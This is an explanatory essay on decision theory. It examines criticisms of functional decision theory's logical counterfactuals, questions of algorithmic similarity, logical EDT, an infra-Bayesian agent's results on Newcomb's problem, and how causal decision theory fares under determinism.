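Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2026) in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, thinks the difficulty is philosophical and the problem is not well posed. She starts with a consistent mathematical theory, such as PA, that can prove what any program returns if it returns anything. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes that a program behaves differently from how it actually does, for instance that it returns 10 when it really returns 5. Any statement that provably implies such a supposition is also a computational logical counterfactual.

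Taylor holds that there are no such counterfactuals. Since FDT needs them, she concludes that it is ill-defined and that nobody can formalise it adequately. For readers who don't accept this, she also defends the weaker claim that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed. She is criticising the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, not its relatives, some of which condition on the algorithm's output instead of intervening on it.

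Her definitions make the obstacle easy to see. If a program returns 5, the theory proves that it does. Adding the assumption that it returns 10 produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows, including that the program gets $0 and that it gets $1 million. Avoiding this would require removing the proof that it returns 5. But that proof uses only the program's code and the ordinary axioms, and without those axioms the theory can't derive the payoffs either. In a causal graph, an intervention can delete one variable's equation and keep the rest, but arithmetic has no separate equation for one program's output.

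If the graph links every program that provably returns the same answer as the agent's, it links too many. Suppose an FDT agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program that cooperates unconditionally. If the agent's algorithm in fact returns "cooperate", the theory can prove that both programs return "cooperate". The agent would then treat its opponent as a twin and go on cooperating, when it should defect and collect the extra $1,000. Linking only programs with identical code avoids this mistake but leaves out any twin whose code contains an extra comment. FDT needs a criterion between these two, and neither logic nor the text of the programs supplies one.

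Philosophers call a conditional whose first part is impossible a counterpossible. On the standard account, every counterpossible is true, just as in the five-and-ten proof. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, points out that FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles, which its creators admit they lack. Such a theory would have to make "If the program returned 10, it would get $10" true and "If the program returned 10, it would get $0" false, without anyone having to know the answer beforehand. An earlier attempt, Chris_Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), set out to provide a philosophical foundation but offered only an informal scheme for others to formalise.

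A defender of FDT can reply that people need no theory of impossible mathematics to reason successfully about what deterministic machines would have done. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) argues for this in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, with a parable that doesn't mention Taylor. A pizzeria in the asteroid belt guarantees the shortest route, and its robot launches a pizza that takes an hour to arrive. The customer sues and shows the court a simulation in which a different launch velocity delivers the pizza in 15 minutes. The robot answers that this route would really have taken six hours. Nobody can refute this claim by observation, because the launch never happened. The robot adds that a faithful simulation would include the robot itself, and so could not contain the other launch, because the robot's programming rules it out.

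The judge accepts the customer's simulation, which models only the pizza's flight and treats the launch velocity as the user's choice. The customer later learns that every delivery robot plans this way. A robot that tries to plan by simulating the whole station sees only its simulated self starting another simulation, and so on until the computer runs out of memory.

This is a good answer to the objection that determinism makes it senseless to compare acts, but it helps FDT less than CDT. The court can leave the robot out of the simulation because the launch velocity enters the story at only one place. In Newcomb's problem the agent's output may enter at two places, the act and the forecast, so whoever builds the simulation has to decide whether to change the forecast along with the act. The parable gives no rule for this. Its narrator ends by wondering whether one could simulate the whole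 station and still use the simulation to make plans.

Defenders can also supply the graph separately for each problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Their equation then gives a definite answer, but two people who draw different arrows will get different answers, and FDT has no rule for deciding which graph is correct. Taylor is right that the theory is incomplete. Her stronger claim, that nobody could complete it, is harder to establish, because it requires ruling out every way of choosing which mathematical facts to keep and which to give up. In its favor, no one has yet proposed a way that isn't tailored to easy cases.

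### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full statement of FDT will need a theory of "algorithmic similarity" as well as one of logical counterfactuals. MacAskill doubts that there is anything for a theory of algorithmic similarity to describe. In the critique that contains the bomb case, he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not.

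If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses the answer's sign, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If the foreigners use the minus sign for positive numbers, the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no further fact about which algorithm either runs until somebody interprets its symbols. An FDT agent's choice in Newcomb's problem might then depend on what the symbols in the predictor's notes mean, and their meaning seems irrelevant to whether she should leave $1,000 behind.

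A defender of FDT need not worry about the calculators. Under either interpretation, both displays would be different if the sum were different. The agent cares whether the forecast depends on her function, and a forecast that reliably reverses her output depends on that function as much as one that matches her output. She only has to know which rule the predictor used to turn his result into money.

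MacAskill's point becomes more serious if any interpretation is allowed. In the smoking lesion problem, having the lesion could stand for "smoke" and not having it for "refrain". With the figures used earlier, the lesion would then give the right answer for 80% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers, like a fairly good copy of the agent's algorithm. An FDT agent who accepted this interpretation would stop smoking. Comparing how each system responds to other inputs can rule out the interpretation. If smoking cost the agent $1,000 instead of being worth that much to her, her algorithm and a good simulation of it would both return "refrain", but the presence or absence of the lesion would not change.

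That test excludes lesions and clearly classifies a simulation that would work for many different inputs. It is less clear about a predictor who has proved only how she will choose in this one problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want his forecast to count as depending on her output, but he has nothing that responds to different inputs as her algorithm does. The statistician who consults records of past participants is even harder to classify, though most examples in the literature are clear cases.

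The question can arise even for two perfect copies if they see different things. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical deterministic agents who can't communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, and volunteers get nothing. Since all the agents must choose alike, either everyone loses $1 or everyone gets nothing, so nobody should volunteer.

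If each agent is told its own serial number from 1 to 1,000, CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer. A version of FDT that chooses whole policies can pick "volunteer if your number is 1, and otherwise don't", which is worth about $999,000 to an agent who hasn't yet seen its number. There are 1,000 equally good policies of this kind, and loops notes that the theory doesn't specify how to break the tie. Since the agents are identical, any fixed rule would work, such as picking the lowest number.

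Under Yudkowsky and Soares's printed equation, the numbered agents intervene on 1,000 different variables. loops isn't sure what this version recommends, but thinks it treats the agents' choices as independent, in which case nobody volunteers. One could instead argue that the variables are closely related, since the same code computes all of them and the serial number doesn't affect the payoffs. This can't be settled from the equation alone, because the answer again depends on the arrows in the graph.

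### Conditioning on the output instead

An agent can avoid logical counterfactuals if it is uncertain about mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth decimal digit of pi may reasonably think it 10% likely to be a 7, even though the digit isn't random. While an agent is still deliberating, it can be uncertain about its own algorithm's output in the same way. It can then condition on each possible output, as an EDT agent conditions on each act, and compare the results. This approach is sometimes called logical EDT.

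An agent that conditions on its own output gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. It doesn't yet know that it will return 10, so P($10 | returns 10) = 1 and P($5 | returns 5) = 1 are both ordinary conditional probabilities. The agent also takes one box when facing an accurate predictor and cooperates with a twin. It never has to assume anything it knows to be impossible, and it uses correlations in its own uncertainty, so it needs no causal arrows between mathematical facts.

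The drawback is that its advice depends on what it hasn't worked out yet. Like an EDT agent, it can't evaluate a choice that it is certain it won't make. Engineers often prevent this in learning systems by having the system try each act at random now and then. In Newcomb's problem, these trials can lead the agent to believe, as a CDT agent does, that two-boxing always pays $1,000 more. Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent intends to do but can't foresee the random trials. If the agent intends to take one box but chance makes it take both, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it intends to take both but chance makes it take one, it gets nothing instead of $1,000.

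Conditioning also brings back the kind of correlation that made EDT give up smoking. Two mathematical facts can be correlated for someone who has worked out neither. An agent might learn that its algorithm returns "refrain" only if some difficult theorem is true, and that it will win money if the theorem is true. Conditioning on "refrain" would make the money seem more likely, though refraining can't make a theorem true. An FDT agent would ignore the correlation if its graph had no arrow from its output to the theorem. Keeping the helpful correlations with predictors while dropping the unhelpful ones with theorems requires a way to tell them apart, which logical EDT was supposed to avoid needing.

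### An infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses a different problem. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about its environment, which works badly if none of them is true. That must often happen when the environment contains the agent and others who are modelling it. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some of its uncertainty without probabilities and choose the policy whose worst possible result is best.

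Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they call the first working agent of this kind. It handles simple problems with a finite number of outcomes. Part of their motivation is a 2021 result by James Bell and colleagues that, in Newcomb-like environments, agents that learn the value of each act from experience can settle only on ratifiable policies. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking both boxes.

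The agent stores a set of evaluators. Each consists of a probability distribution μ over what might happen, a scale λ and an offset b, and values a policy at

λ × (expected return under μ) + b

The agent finds the lowest of these values for each policy and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. When it observes something, it adds to the offset the expected return from the possibilities that the observation has ruled out, whereas a Bayesian would ignore them. This helps keep its ranking of policies consistent with its ranking before the observation, much as an FDT agent facing transparent boxes still counts the case in which box B is empty.

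In their version of Newcomb's problem the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. The predictor, whose accuracy α lies between 0.5 and 1, reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average reward is therefore:

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Always taking one box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55. Lewis's formula, (1 + r)/2, gives the same threshold, since r is 1/10 here. At 90% accuracy, one-boxers average $9 and two-boxers $2. Over 1,000 simulated episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent took both boxes when accuracy was below the threshold and one box when it was above, and its rewards matched the calculated optimum. Aryal and colleagues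 report that the same approach also finds the best policy in a coordination game and in a version of Death in Damascus where the cities are not equally attractive. Some of these problems require the agent to randomise.

Aryal and colleagues say that the agent takes one box "for the correct reason", whereas EDT fails to model the causal structure. But they gave the agent the rewards, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on its policy, so it had nothing left to learn and no use for worst-case reasoning. It took one box because it compared policies using the right formula for the predictor's response to each. An updateless CDT agent with the same formula would do the same. The experiment confirms that an agent can handle Newcomb's problem without logical counterfactuals when the predictor reads its policy, but it doesn't test whether an agent could find out that a predictor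 is reading it.

Worst-case reasoning makes a difference in other experiments in the same paper. In one, an agent repeatedly picks one of two levers, and in risky worlds the lever that usually gives the higher reward occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. When nearly all worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent had been told that nearly all were safe, its median shortfall from the best possible result was about 610, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When nearly all worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse because of its caution, with a median shortfall of about 40, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

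### Acts that a deterministic CDT agent won't perform

CDT agents also compare acts that they will never perform. This causes no trouble in the five-and-ten problem, because a CDT agent sets its act to "take the $10" and calculates that it would have $10. It doesn't need to suppose that its program returns anything different, just as a person who pushes a barometer's needle doesn't need to suppose that the air pressure has changed.

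If the laws of nature are deterministic, however, the agent could have acted differently only if the laws or the distant past had been different. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, explains that standard theories of counterfactuals have to reject one of two plausible claims about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently: that no law of nature would have been violated, and that the universe would still have begun in the same way. For most choices it doesn't matter which claim a theory rejects, because neither the laws nor the beginning of the universe affects the payoff.

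It does make a difference if someone bets on them. Consider an example of a kind that Arif Ahmed devised. An agent who is certain of determinism must accept one of two bets on the proposition that the distant past was such as to lead her to accept the second:

| | The past leads to the second bet | The past leads to the first bet |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the first bet | $10 | −$1 |
| She accepts the second bet | $1 | −$10 |

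A CDT agent who holds the distant past fixed, because she can't influence it, accepts the first bet, which is $9 better in each column. But if she accepts it, the past led her to do so, and she loses $1, whereas she would have won $1 by accepting the second bet. She knows all this beforehand. The laws and the past together act as a perfect predictor, so two of the four cells in the table can't occur.

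Causal theorists have proposed ways out. Gallow gives an account of counterfactuals on which both of the plausible claims can be true. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, answers Adam Elga's dilemma for CDT about determinism. She treats the laws as predictors and relies on the way CDT's recommendation can change as the agent becomes more confident of what she will do, as in Death in Damascus. Neither proposal requires an account of what would be true if a piece of arithmetic were different.

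Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that CDT has the same general kind of problem as FDT, but CDT's arises only when the agent's payoff depends on the distant past or the laws of nature.
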